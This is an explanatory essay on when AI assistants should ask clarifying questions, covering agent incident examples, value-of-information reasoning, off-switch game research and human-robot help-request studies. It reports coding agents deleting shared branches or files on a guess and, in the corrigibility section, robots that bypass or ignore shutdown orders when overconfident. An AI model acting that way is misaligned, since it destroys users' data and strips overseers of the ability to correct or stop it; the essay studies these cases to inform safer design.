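# How users react when AI assistants ask questions, and whether that pushes products away from asking

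## What it means for an AI assistant to ask, and why asking might be penalised

AI assistants are programs that use large language models to answer questions or carry out tasks described in ordinary language. Some only reply in text, while others, called agents, use tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or sending email. Ordinary language leaves things out, so an assistant can often reasonably interpret a request in more than one way. It can then guess what the user meant or ask. People's reactions to its questions affect more than that one conversation, because companies train and adjust their assistants partly on the reactions of users and paid raters.

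Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up the old files". The project folder holds last year's logs, a directory named "old_results" with the only copy of some measurements, and source files that nobody has edited for two years but the program still loads. "Old" might mean untouched, superseded or unused. "Clean up" might mean delete, compress or move. The request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out information the agent needs to choose between different results. The agent could act on any of these readings in seconds, but it could undo only some of them.

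*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes cases adapted from its internal incident log in which coding agents acted on a guess about what the user wanted. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched their names against a pattern and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user typed "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how the maker of ChatGPT wants its models to behave, gives a similar example in which the user wants a tidy desktop and the assistant deletes all the files.

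Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, describe users' first requests as often underspecified, which leaves the model to fill in the users' preferences by itself. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with software engineering, says that agents that proceed on a vague instruction can waste computation or fail the task, while agents that ask too many questions can waste the user's effort without improving anything.

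### Five kinds of message that can look alike

An assistant asks a clarifying question to learn what the user wants before it answers or continues. A coding agent told to delete old files, for example, might ask whether "old" covers only the logs or also source files that nobody has edited. The answer determines which files it deletes. A permission prompt comes later, when the agent has chosen an action and asks the user to approve or refuse it, for instance by showing the delete command with a yes and a no. Clicking "no" keeps the files but doesn't clarify what "old" meant unless the programmer adds a reason.

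Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes permission prompts from clarifying questions. At a permission prompt, the user can allow the action, change it first, refuse it with an explanation, or approve it and let matching actions skip the prompt in future. For clarification, the model writes one to four questions with two to four options each, and the developer can add a box for a free answer. Both kinds of request take the user's time and attention, and both pause the work until the user replies, indefinitely if necessary.

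In a help request, a robot or agent asks a person to do something it cannot do or to tell it something it does not know. If the archive drive needs a password, the coding agent has to ask for it, however clear the instruction was. OpenAI gives the example of a user who sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The request is clear, but the assistant does not know the name of the medication, so it should ask. Abstention means declining to answer because the system does not know. In the pill case, OpenAI treats both a bare "I can't answer that" and a confident guess of ibuprofen as violations. It accepts abstention in other cases, such as when a user wants the cryptographic hash of an unusual word and the assistant has no tool to compute it.

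A follow-up offer is another kind of question. After the files are deleted, the agent might ask, "Would you like me to set up a weekly clean-up?" The task doesn't depend on the reply. Some of these offers are useful, and others only prolong the chat. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation, and it includes an instruction not to try to draw another message out of a user who is ready to leave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A company that did want more time on site would have a motive to encourage follow-up offers and, quite possibly, to remove permission prompts, so evidence about "questions" in general could be badly misleading.

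Some messages are part permission prompt and part clarifying question. For example, when a user wants old promotional emails deleted and unread newsletters cancelled, OpenAI's preferred reply proposes to show a list before unsubscribing and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them, then invites changes.

An assistant can also answer based on a guess and say that it is guessing. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI prefers a reply that covers Rochester, New York, and invites the user to say if they meant another Rochester. It treats stopping to ask "New York or Minnesota?" as a violation. If a user wants a Valentine's card for their husband, OpenAI wants the assistant to ask first, because a generic card would not help the user much. These examples date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision in August 2026, but the main changes listed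 concern other matters, such as conversations with teenagers.

### Why safety researchers value deference

Deference means leaving a decision to a person when the system is unsure what that person wants or would approve. Clarifying questions and permission prompts are both forms of deference. Follow-up offers are not, and help requests count only when the system lacks information about the person's wishes.

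The safety argument for asking starts from the difficulty of stating a goal completely. A system that faithfully pursues a badly stated goal will do damage, and it is easiest to correct before it acts. For example, a programmer who sees "old_results" on a list of files to be deleted can take it off the list, but one who finds out after the deletion needs a backup to recover it.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one robot and one human. The robot has a plan but does not know exactly how much it is worth to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, announce it and wait for the human to allow or stop it, or switch itself off. If the robot's only aim is to do what the human values, and the human judges the plan correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. If the plan is good, the human allows it and the robot carries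 it out, as it would have without waiting. If the plan is bad, the human stops it, which serves the robot's own aim.

The same reasoning applies to the folder. Suppose the agent's evidence makes it 90% likely that "old_results" is junk. Showing the list to the programmer leads to the same deletion in nine cases out of ten and saves the measurements in the tenth. A robot that is certain of its goal learns nothing from the human's decision, and if the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot has a reason to bypass the off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the game models any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, not only emergencies.

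The argument for deferring to a human depends on how likely the agent and the human each are to decide correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. A similar problem arises in ordinary products when an adult stops reading the prompts. Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for users clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

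The system's own uncertainty also matters. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is only imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. An overconfident system lacks this reason to ask. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that an agent that can get the same information elsewhere may do better to bypass the person, learn, and then decide. That is alarming when an off switch is involved, but it may be welcome in the folder example, where the agent could check which files the program loads without interrupting anybody.

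The basic game also assigns no penalty to the time the human spends answering, though the programmer loses time while waiting for an answer. A formal account of the value of deferring has to include this loss, and users' impatience could be part of it.

### How human preferences train a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of documents. This makes it fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, but does not make it a dependable assistant. Developers usually then train it on example conversations, and after that on people's judgements of its replies.

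In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two responses to the same request and a rater picks the better one. That judgement is a preference label. Developers use a large set of labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a score. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

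P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean an even chance. Developers then adjust the assistant over many rounds so that it produces responses with higher scores.

Suppose that, for requests like the folder clean-up, raters prefer a response that gets on with the job in seven pairs out of ten and a clarifying question in the other three. The reward model would learn to score acting about 0.85 higher than asking. The next stage of training favours the higher score rather than matching the raters' split, so a 70% preference for acting can turn into something the assistant does nearly every time. Developers commonly limit this shift by adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The method has no built-in bias against questions, and if the raters had split the other way, it would have produced an assistant that asks too much.

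Besides preference labels, developers can use ratings from users or automatic checks, such as whether an agent's code passes its tests. Any of these signals might undervalue a good question, since a rater may judge a guess before its consequences appear.

### The suspected chain from a question to a changed product

The worry is that commercial pressure could discourage AI assistants from asking questions, through five steps. The assistant is unsure, it asks, the user reacts, the company records that reaction as a rating or a product metric (a number it tracks to judge its product, such as retention or completed tasks), and training or product settings change so that later versions ask less. The worry is justified only if every step occurs.

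The system must detect that it is unsure before it can ask. If the model settles on one meaning of "old files" and misses the others, it will not ask, whether or not users are impatient with questions.

An assistant must also have a way to ask. Developers who build on Anthropic's software can restrict which tools the model can use, and Anthropic warns that Claude cannot ask users clarifying questions if developers leave the question tool off the list. Helper agents started by a main agent do not have the tool. In such products, the lack of questions results from a design decision made before any user reacted.

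The third link holds only if users dislike the question itself, and enough to outweigh a better result. People may object to a vague question, or to one that the agent could have settled by looking in the folder, and still welcome a good one. They may also be comparing the question with a correct guess that they imagine the agent would have made. The programmer whose agent deleted "old_results" without asking might be satisfied for several weeks before noticing a problem.

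Users' reactions to questions are hard to record. Anthropic's system prompt mentions a thumbs-down button for feedback, but a thumbs-down does not by itself identify what annoyed the user, and a user who is annoyed but answers anyway leaves no complaint. Asking could even improve some metrics, since an extra exchange adds to the number of messages and a question that saves a task from failing adds to the number of completed tasks. Preference labels often come from paid raters, whose own files are not at risk.

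For the last link to hold, the company must respond to the record by having the assistant ask fewer questions rather than better ones. It could do this unintentionally, since OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with its own published guidance. It could also do it deliberately and quickly by editing a setting such as the system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found a new section on acting versus clarifying. It says that when a request leaves out minor details, the person "typically wants Claude to make a reasonable attempt now", and that the model should ask first only if it cannot answer without the missing information. The model should also try its tools before asking the user.

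That edit clearly moved a product setting towards fewer questions. It rests on a claim about what people want, but the text does not show whether the claim came from ratings, metrics or the staff's own judgement. Not all the instructions discourage questions. In the November 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model to attempt even an ambiguous query before asking and to keep to one question per reply, but also to ask for both age and weight when a parent requests a child's medicine dose without giving either.

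Users who are annoyed by permission prompts can turn them off themselves, without the company receiving a rating or changing the model. Anthropic's coding agent asks by default before it runs commands or changes files, but users can choose auto-approve settings that let it act without asking permission for each step. Anthropic gives approval fatigue as a reason for building its newer automatic mode, so at least one company has publicly linked users' weariness with permission prompts to a change in its product.

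A fall in the number of questions would not by itself show that user reactions had pushed assistants into asking too little. An agent that can work out from the project's history which files are safe to delete has less need to ask, and the programmer loses nothing if it doesn't. It is more worrying if an agent is still unsure and deletes the files anyway. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how often a question would have changed the result.

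## When a question is worth its cost

A question takes some of the user's time for certain and may save more of it later. Suppose an agent's guess is right with probability p, and an attempt that draws on the user's answer is right with probability q. An error costs the user L minutes and a question costs c minutes. If the agent guesses, the user loses (1 − p)L on average. If it asks, the user loses (1 − q)L to the errors that remain, plus c for the question. Asking is cheaper when

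(q − p)L > c

The agent may not do the work properly even after a clear answer, so q is usually below 1. The benefit of asking comes only from the mistakes that the answer would prevent.

Suppose the agent cleaning up the programmer's old files guesses correctly 80% of the time and gets the job right 95% of the time after asking. A mistake takes 40 minutes to repair. The question takes 2 minutes to read and answer but saves an average of 0.15 × 40 = 6 minutes of repairs, so the agent should ask.

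Small changes can reverse this. If the agent moves the files to a recoverable bin and a mistake takes only 10 minutes to fix, the answer saves 1.5 minutes and the agent should guess. If a mistake would destroy the only copy of measurements that took two eight-hour days to make, the answer saves 144 minutes.

If the agent also has to wait 10 minutes for the reply, the question takes 12 minutes to save 6, so the agent should not ask. Counting the full wait is fair only if the programmer needs the result immediately. Someone who is busy with other work loses less from the wait, but may lose more from the interruption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research by Adamczyk and Bailey, who showed that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task, and by Mark and colleagues, who measured how hard it is to recover from a badly timed one.

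Over 100 tasks like the original one, asking every time takes 200 minutes of users' attention and saves 600 minutes of repairs. But the answers prevent a mistake in only about 15 of the tasks. In the rest, the user spends two minutes answering and gets much the same result as they would have without the question. Even in those 15, users don't see the mistake that the question prevented. So asking every time can save time on average and still seem like a nuisance to most users.

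### The value of an answer

The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general version to language models. The agent starts with probabilities for the different things the user might want, and finds the action with the highest expected value. It then imagines each possible answer to a question, updates the probabilities and finds the best action again:

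value of a question = Σ P(answer) × (value of the best action after that answer) − (value of the best action now)

The agent asks a question if the answer's expected benefit to its decision outweighs the burden of asking. An answer that wouldn't change the agent's choice has no value, however uncertain the agent was. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark paper, builds this principle into its scoring. It sets up each task as an optimisation problem, so that software can calculate how much worse the plan could turn out if the agent never learned a given fact. It also includes control facts that make no difference to the plan.

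A fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure", leaves out the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested agents on a guessing game in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and naming the right disease earned 10. Suppose asking a question deducts 0.05 points and raises the chance of a correct guess by three percentage points. The answer adds an expected 0.03 points for the animal and 0.3 for the disease, so only the disease question is worth asking.

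The best strategy in their game also changed with the penalty for asking a question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, Dong and colleagues found that their method beat every simpler strategy when each question deducted between 0.01 and 0.05 points. At 0.20 points per question, an agent that never asked scored 0 and their method scored −0.96, so it was still asking questions that lost more points than the answers gained.

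The penalty for asking a question, c, is mostly guesswork. Dong and colleagues use the same penalty for every question, though a fifth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first, and they call modelling people's mental effort an open problem. In one of its tests, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) instead applies no penalty to a message within a word limit, then raises the penalty steadily until the message is twice that length. Neither formula is based on measurements of users, and an error in c can reverse the decision as easily as an error in p.

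### When the company sees only part of the loss

The rule counts everything the user loses, but a company sees only the part that reaches its ratings, complaints or product metrics. Suppose users notice and blame the product for only 30% of the loss from mistakes. They might discover some errors months later and attribute others to their own vague instructions. The recorded gain from asking then falls from 6 minutes to 1.8. If the record includes the full 2 minutes lost to the question, because users feel that loss at once and know its source, a product tuned to the record stops asking, even though each question would have saved the user 4 minutes overall.

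The 30% in this illustration is invented, and a real company might not tune its product so mechanically. The result depends on the company recording the burden of questions better than the harm from mistakes. If half the irritation at questions also goes unrecorded, their recorded burden falls to 1 minute, and the product keeps asking.

In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) conjecture that chatbots answer too readily because of a similar gap in how developers train them. The best chatbot for a user produces the most value over a whole conversation, minus the effort of reading and replying. Standard training on preference labels instead rewards the value that a rater sees in a single response. A clarifying question requires effort from the user immediately, while its benefit comes in a later response that the rater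 may never see. The rater also has to guess what the user wanted.

They also tested chatbots on recommendation tasks with simulated users. Prompting the chatbots to ask clarifying questions when appropriate improved results when requests left out important details, but the advantage disappeared as requests became more complete. The rule predicts this, because q − p shrinks when the request already contains the answer. However, simulated users show impatience only if they are programmed to.

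### Horvitz's principles for interrupting people

Software designers faced this problem well before chatbots. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set out twelve principles for programs that share control with their users. Horvitz wanted such programs to weigh benefits, drawbacks and uncertainty before acting, and to choose moments when the user could spare the attention. A program unsure of the user's goal should ask, but should take into account that it is "potentially bothering a user needlessly". Other principles limit the harm from mistakes: users should be able to dismiss unwanted help easily, and an uncertain program should do less but do it correctly. The rest include courtesy, remembering recent interactions and learning from the user's behaviour.

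Horvitz's test system, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar program. It read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if not. The values below are invented, but have the pattern that Horvitz describes:

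| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Weighting each value by its probability gives two thresholds. LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 75%, and act if it is above 75%.

If the user is concentrating on something else, and both values for asking fall by 0.2 as a result, asking is never the best option. The program should then switch straight from doing nothing to acting at about 53%. In some cases where it would have asked, it now does nothing, and in others it acts without asking. Horvitz adds that unwanted actions also do more harm when a user is deep in another task, which pushes the threshold for acting back up.

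LookOut had ways to make its questions less of a burden. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely the user was to want help. Users could also set the thresholds themselves. Data from several users showed that people wanted more time before an offer of help when the message was longer. Horvitz did not report whether LookOut saved its users time overall.

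### The off-switch game in numbers

The off-switch game applies the same reasoning to permission. Let U be the plan's value to the human, with 0 for doing nothing. If the robot decides alone, it can get the larger of E[U], the plan's average value, and 0. A human who judges correctly allows the plan only when U is positive, so proposing it is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Deferring therefore gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

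Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Deferring to the human is worth 8, because the human blocks the plan when it is bad, so deferring gains 4 over acting at once. The ask-or-guess rule gives the same figure, because an answer prevents a loss of 20 in 20% of cases.

A clarifying question could do better than this permission prompt. When the human refuses permission, the outcome improves from −20 to 0, but the job remains undone. If the human's answer instead led the robot to another plan worth +10, the gain would be 6.

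The benefit of asking shrinks as the assistant becomes more confident in its plan. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an assistant might book an expensive hotel. If the booking's value is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the figures are 40 and 40.5. The assistant still gains 0.5 by asking, but any drawback of asking larger than that would outweigh the gain.

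*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that when the game includes a penalty for asking, the robot's best choice can be to act without asking, even when it is somewhat unsure. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug or touches a couch cushion. It would do almost nothing its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. Gleave prefers a robot that asks only when it is really uncertain, provided it estimates its own uncertainty accurately.

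### When the human or the robot is wrong

Human mistakes reduce the gain as well. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives a formula for this. Deferring is worth

P(good plan) × P(human allows it) × average gain − P(bad plan) × P(human allows it) × average loss

In the example with +10 and −20, suppose the human makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8, and the gain over acting falls from 4 to 2.8. If asking also reduces the value by 3, the robot should act without asking. Without that reduction, deferring is better than acting only if the human is wrong less than a third of the time.

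The formula also applies to a person who approves everything without reading it. Deferring to that person is worth 8 − 4 = 4, the same as acting without permission, and the person still loses the time spent clicking. Users with approval fatigue could reasonably find permission prompts pointless, and the prompts are pointless partly because these users don't read them.

Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned against simply programming it to be less sure of itself. They found that an underconfident robot becomes ineffective, and that its effectiveness drops more steeply when it has more actions to choose from.

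A human can also judge badly for lack of information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant with code for deleting files. The code works on either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for, and the user knows which version is installed. The four combinations are equally likely:

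| Installed version | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks "may I run this?" without saying what the code is for, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking, since the worst result is −1, and asks only about the 2.0 code. If the assistant always asks and says which version the code is for, the user can approve only the two combinations that work, which raises the average to 2. So if asking carries no penalty, always asking is better than asking selectively in this game, but only when the prompt says which version the code is for. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone.

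Neth raises the possibility that the robot misunderstands the reply. In the hotel example with a range of −10 to 90, mistaking yes for no, or no for yes, 2% of the time would reduce the value of asking from 40.5 to about 39.7. Booking without asking would then be slightly better, because the robot is already so confident that asking adds little even when it understands every reply.

Researchers disagree about what a robot should do when it thinks the human is mistaken. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that uses the orders it receives to infer what the human values. If the human sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model of those values is sound, a robot that occasionally disobeys serves the human better than one that always obeys. In their simulations, the disobedient robot could do worse when its model left out things the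 human cared about. They therefore recommended erring towards obedience for the time being. They also proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model can explain them.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, was more worried about faulty models. In one of his examples, a robot has a 10% chance of a programming error that makes it count a loss of 50 points as a large gain. A robot with this error ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that the human must be mistaken. The damaging situation arises half the time, so the error loses 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points the game can yield at best. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summed up the dispute as whether ignoring such an order is a feature or a bug.

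Carey's objection applies to ordinary questions too, because the agent has to estimate p before it can use the rule. If the folder agent estimates a 95% chance of guessing correctly when the true figure is 80%, it calculates that an answer would save nothing and deletes the files without asking. Carey found that a robot with a hard-coded response to the shutdown order could have an average value of 0.9 even with the programming error, unless it could avoid the situations in which the order was available. A permission prompt gives similar protection if software outside the model enforces it, since the prompt appears however confident the agent is, though this means it also appears unnecessarily when the agent is right.

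## What experiments with robots found, and how much applies to language models

The ask-or-guess rule depends on c, the burden a question places on the person who answers it, and theorists mostly assume a value for c. Robotics researchers have been collecting evidence about this burden for more than a decade, because their robots get stuck and need help from people nearby. For example, a robot without arms has to ask someone to press a lift button. Most of the robotics experiments study requests for help rather than clarifying questions.

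### Whether asking makes a robot seem less capable

*VADER* (Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas et al., 2024) describes a control system in which a language model plans a robot's work step by step and a vision model checks whether each step succeeded. If a step fails, the planner can ask another robot or a person for help. In the experiment, nineteen volunteers came to an office kitchen where a robot had to clear a table, but two chairs blocked its way. Each volunteer saw the robot twice. In one session it asked aloud for help, and in the other it gave up without asking.

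After each session the volunteers rated eight statements on a seven-point scale. Only one difference was statistically significant. When the robot asked, they unsurprisingly agreed more strongly that they had been able to help it (4.42 against 1.53). Their ratings of the robot's success, their trust in it and their wish to work with it again did not differ significantly.

Ahn and colleagues had too little data to support their conclusion that asking for help did not make the robot seem incompetent. They had 18 complete sets of answers and used a strict significance threshold to allow for the eight comparisons, so the experiment would usually miss a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. Asking could have moderately harmed or improved the robot's reputation without the experiment detecting it.

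The robot that asked for help always finished the task, but surprisingly, people did not rate it as significantly more successful than the robot that gave up. Delay may be part of the reason. Sessions with a request lasted more than 15 minutes, against 5 without one, and the robot spent over 65% of that time waiting for its language model to respond. The questionnaire also confused people, who gave the robot that never asked a higher score for asking "in a timely fashion". Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some questionnaire statements wrongly implied that the robot asked for help in both sessions. They also acknowledge that their volunteers watched the robot continuously, whereas in ordinary use its requests would interrupt people who were doing something else.

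### What the robot says when it asks

A larger experiment varied the wording of the request. Cameron, Loh and colleagues (2016), in *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance*, showed 364 people a 90-second video of a robot guiding a visitor through a building. The robot couldn't operate the lift, so in every version it told the visitor which buttons to press. The versions differed in whether the robot also mentioned its limitations (for instance, that it could not reach the buttons), its intentions (such as calling the lift), both or neither.

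People who heard about the limitations liked the robot more (3.77 against 3.24, a large effect). They also found it much clearer whether, why and how the visitor should help, with ambiguity ratings averaging 1.87 on a seven-point scale, against 3.52 for the others. They were slightly more willing to use such a robot (4.57 against 4.26), and further analysis linked this to liking the robot, not to the clearer request. Stating intentions raised liking a little but did not significantly change willingness.

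The paper's title goes beyond what Cameron and colleagues measured. Nobody in the experiment assisted a robot, and the questions about willingness were about whether the robot would be fun to use and whether people would use it in an unfamiliar building. The robot's lines about its limitations were also friendlier ("good thing you're here to do that for me"), so friendliness may explain much of the effect. Since the robot asked for help in every video, the experiment can't show whether asking is better than not asking.

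The study offers some reassurance about admitting a weakness. Trust in the robot did not change significantly when it stated its limitations, and a sample of 364 would probably have revealed even a fairly small drop. Cameron and colleagues suggest caution, however, because the robot did everything else correctly. Admitting a limitation might reduce trust more if the robot had already led the visitor to the wrong floor.

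People can also comply with a request they dislike. In *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch, 2024), 24 people met a delivery robot in virtual reality. The robot needed them to move out of its way, press a traffic-light button or push it free. It asked by speaking, showing a sad face or projecting a simple game onto the ground. In the pushing scene, it projected Pac-Man ghosts in the direction it needed to go.

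People helped in 209 of 216 encounters, including 70 of the 72 in which the robot spoke. They found speech the clearest of the three methods but also the least polite. Sixteen of the 24 people commented on its rudeness, and some said they felt ordered around. They were most willing to help the robot that used a game, but willingness differed significantly between the methods only when the robot needed a push, the kind of help that took the most effort.

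The spoken requests were blunt. A computer voice said "Please let me pass", then "I am going to be late". Better wording might have made them less rude. The participants had also set aside an hour for the experiment and had nowhere else to be, so the high rate of help is weak evidence of how people would respond on a busy street.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, then tried a much less demanding request outdoors. Over nine days at three locations, they remotely steered a small delivery-style robot and staged moments when it seemed unsure about an obstacle, such as a puddle covered in leaves. Binocular-like lenses opened on the robot. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw the obstacle highlighted, with a request for help, and could answer aloud.

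Most people walked past the robot without giving it much attention. The team added a waving flag, which did not noticeably help, and later a two-note beep. The street experiment did not test a spoken request, which might have stopped more passers-by but also annoyed more of them.

### How often it asks, and how busy people are

The most informative experiment on the effect of how often a robot asks for help used a simple online game. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) had 140 people play a computer technician doing maintenance around an office. A mail robot crossed each player's path 20 times. Depending on the player's group, it asked the player to lead it to a room in as few as one in five of those meetings or as many as all of them. Some maintenance tasks had no time limit, some left barely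 enough time to help the robot as well, and some left barely enough time for the task itself.

The robot made 1,260 requests. Players led it to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "can't help" 21.3% of the time and ignored it 45.3% of the time. The rest were mostly mistakes. Players helped much less when they were busy. How often the robot asked made no significant difference when they had free time, but the busier they were, the more frequent requests put them off. Nanavati and colleagues fitted this formula to the results:

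P(player helps) = 1 / (1 + e^−f), where f = h − 0.05 − 5.90b − 8.60bρ

Here b is how busy the player is, ρ is the share of the last five meetings at which the robot asked, and h is the player's own helpfulness, with an average of 0. Because ρ appears only multiplied by b, frequency has no effect when b is 0. For a player of average helpfulness, the formula gives these chances of help:

| | Robot asks at one meeting in five | Robot asks at every meeting |
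|---|---|---|
| Free time (b = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Moderately busy (b = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Very busy (b = 1/3) | 7% | Under 1% |

Unlike in the formula, help in the real data did not fall steadily as requests became more frequent. People also differed so much that the average reaction to being asked describes few of them. During free time, the formula gives a 92% chance of help from someone one standard deviation more helpful than average and an 8% chance from someone one standard deviation less helpful.

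In a second experiment, with 100 people, the robot used the formula to decide when to ask and learned how helpful each player was as it went along. Nanavati and colleagues compared it with two simpler robots, one that treated everybody as equally helpful and one that ignored how busy people were.

| Robot | Requests per player | Times helped |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the person and how busy they are | 7.76 | 3.83 |
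| Considers only how busy they are | 9.64 | 3.26 |
| Considers only the person | 10.40 | 3.48 |

About half of the first robot's requests succeeded, compared with a third for the other two. It got at least as much help while bothering people less. The players were paid volunteers and lost only game points by helping, so the percentages may not hold in a real office. Nanavati and colleagues expect the same factors to matter there, though perhaps to a different degree.

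The frequency of requests mattered more in an earlier survey. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) asked 50 people when they would help CoBot, a robot that carried messages and objects around a university building but had no arms. Their stated willingness depended significantly on whether they were in a meeting, how recently the robot had last asked and how often it had asked that week. The two results may be compatible, because the survey asked people to imagine weeks of requests, while the game lasted about half an hour. People may also be poor at predicting how they would react.

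Rosenthal and Veloso had shown in earlier work that office workers would leave their desks to help a robot, for example by moving chairs out of its way. Their survey added a question about wasted effort, in which CoBot fetches someone from an office to press a lift button and that person finds somebody else already at the lift. In that case 47% said they would be willing to help again within eight hours, compared with 69% if nobody else had been there. 80% said they would be more likely to help from their office if the robot had first checked for somebody at the lift.

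A more recent experiment, *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), used an agent that runs on a language model. People worked on household tasks in a simulated home with one of three versions of the agent. One never communicated, one communicated constantly, and one communicated only when its uncertainty seemed to justify it. People trusted the selective agent significantly more than the silent one and rated its behaviour as more appropriate. Some said it was hard to feel that they were collaborating with the silent agent without dialogue. Participants also complained that the constant communicator's frequent questions disrupted the work. The selective agent needed the fewest steps to finish. The communication included more than questions, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of asking, but like the office game, it suggests that well-chosen requests are better than constant ones.

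### Where a language model's situation differs

VADER's silent robot stopped at the chairs, but a language model can almost always produce something instead of stopping. The programmer would probably welcome a question about what "old files" meant if the coding agent's only alternative were to leave the folder untouched. But the agent can also delete a plausible set of files and report that the job is done. Users may therefore compare its question with a finished task, which should make them less patient than the people in the kitchen.

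None of the experiments in which a robot asked people for physical help or directions compared asking with guessing. The mail robot, for example, could have left a parcel in the most likely room and let the players judge the result. *From Assumptions to Actions* comes closer, because its silent agent kept working without consulting anyone. People trusted that agent less than the selective one, which suggests that they don't always prefer uninterrupted work. But they worked alongside the agent and could see what it was doing, whereas a programmer who leaves an agent to tidy a folder may see only its final report.

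That difference in visibility probably makes asking less popular, for two reasons. People can see why a robot waiting at a closed lift needs help, but nothing on the programmer's screen shows that the agent has found three meanings of "old", so its question can look unnecessary. And if the agent guesses wrong, the programmer may not notice, and so won't blame it as they would a stuck robot.

People in Cameron and colleagues' experiment found the robot's request much clearer when it said what it couldn't do. A coding agent could likewise say that "old_results" might hold the only copy of some measurements before asking whether to delete it. Nobody has shown that this makes users like the question more, and in the lift experiment, willingness to use the robot was associated with liking, not clarity.

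Two other experiments bear on errors that people fail to notice. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), a robot recommended answers to test questions, and five of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers varied how competent and attentive it seemed, then counted how often people chose its wrong answers. The paper's subtitle states the finding: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong". In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), people solved puzzles with a robot that either offered encouragement and clarification when they seemed to struggle, or gave only direct, task-related answers. People trusted the more responsive robot more, but their accuracy on the puzzles did not reliably differ. The study was a small pilot without fully random groups, and the advantage in trust shrank when the robot and the person had trouble understanding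 each other.

In both experiments the robot offered help, so neither shows how people react when a robot requests it. They suggest that people judge a machine partly by its manner when they can't easily check its answers. This could benefit a language model that guesses fluently, but also one that asks an attentive question. Nanavati and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who had seen a robot fail were less likely to help it. No experiment has kept the request the same and varied only how visible the failure was.

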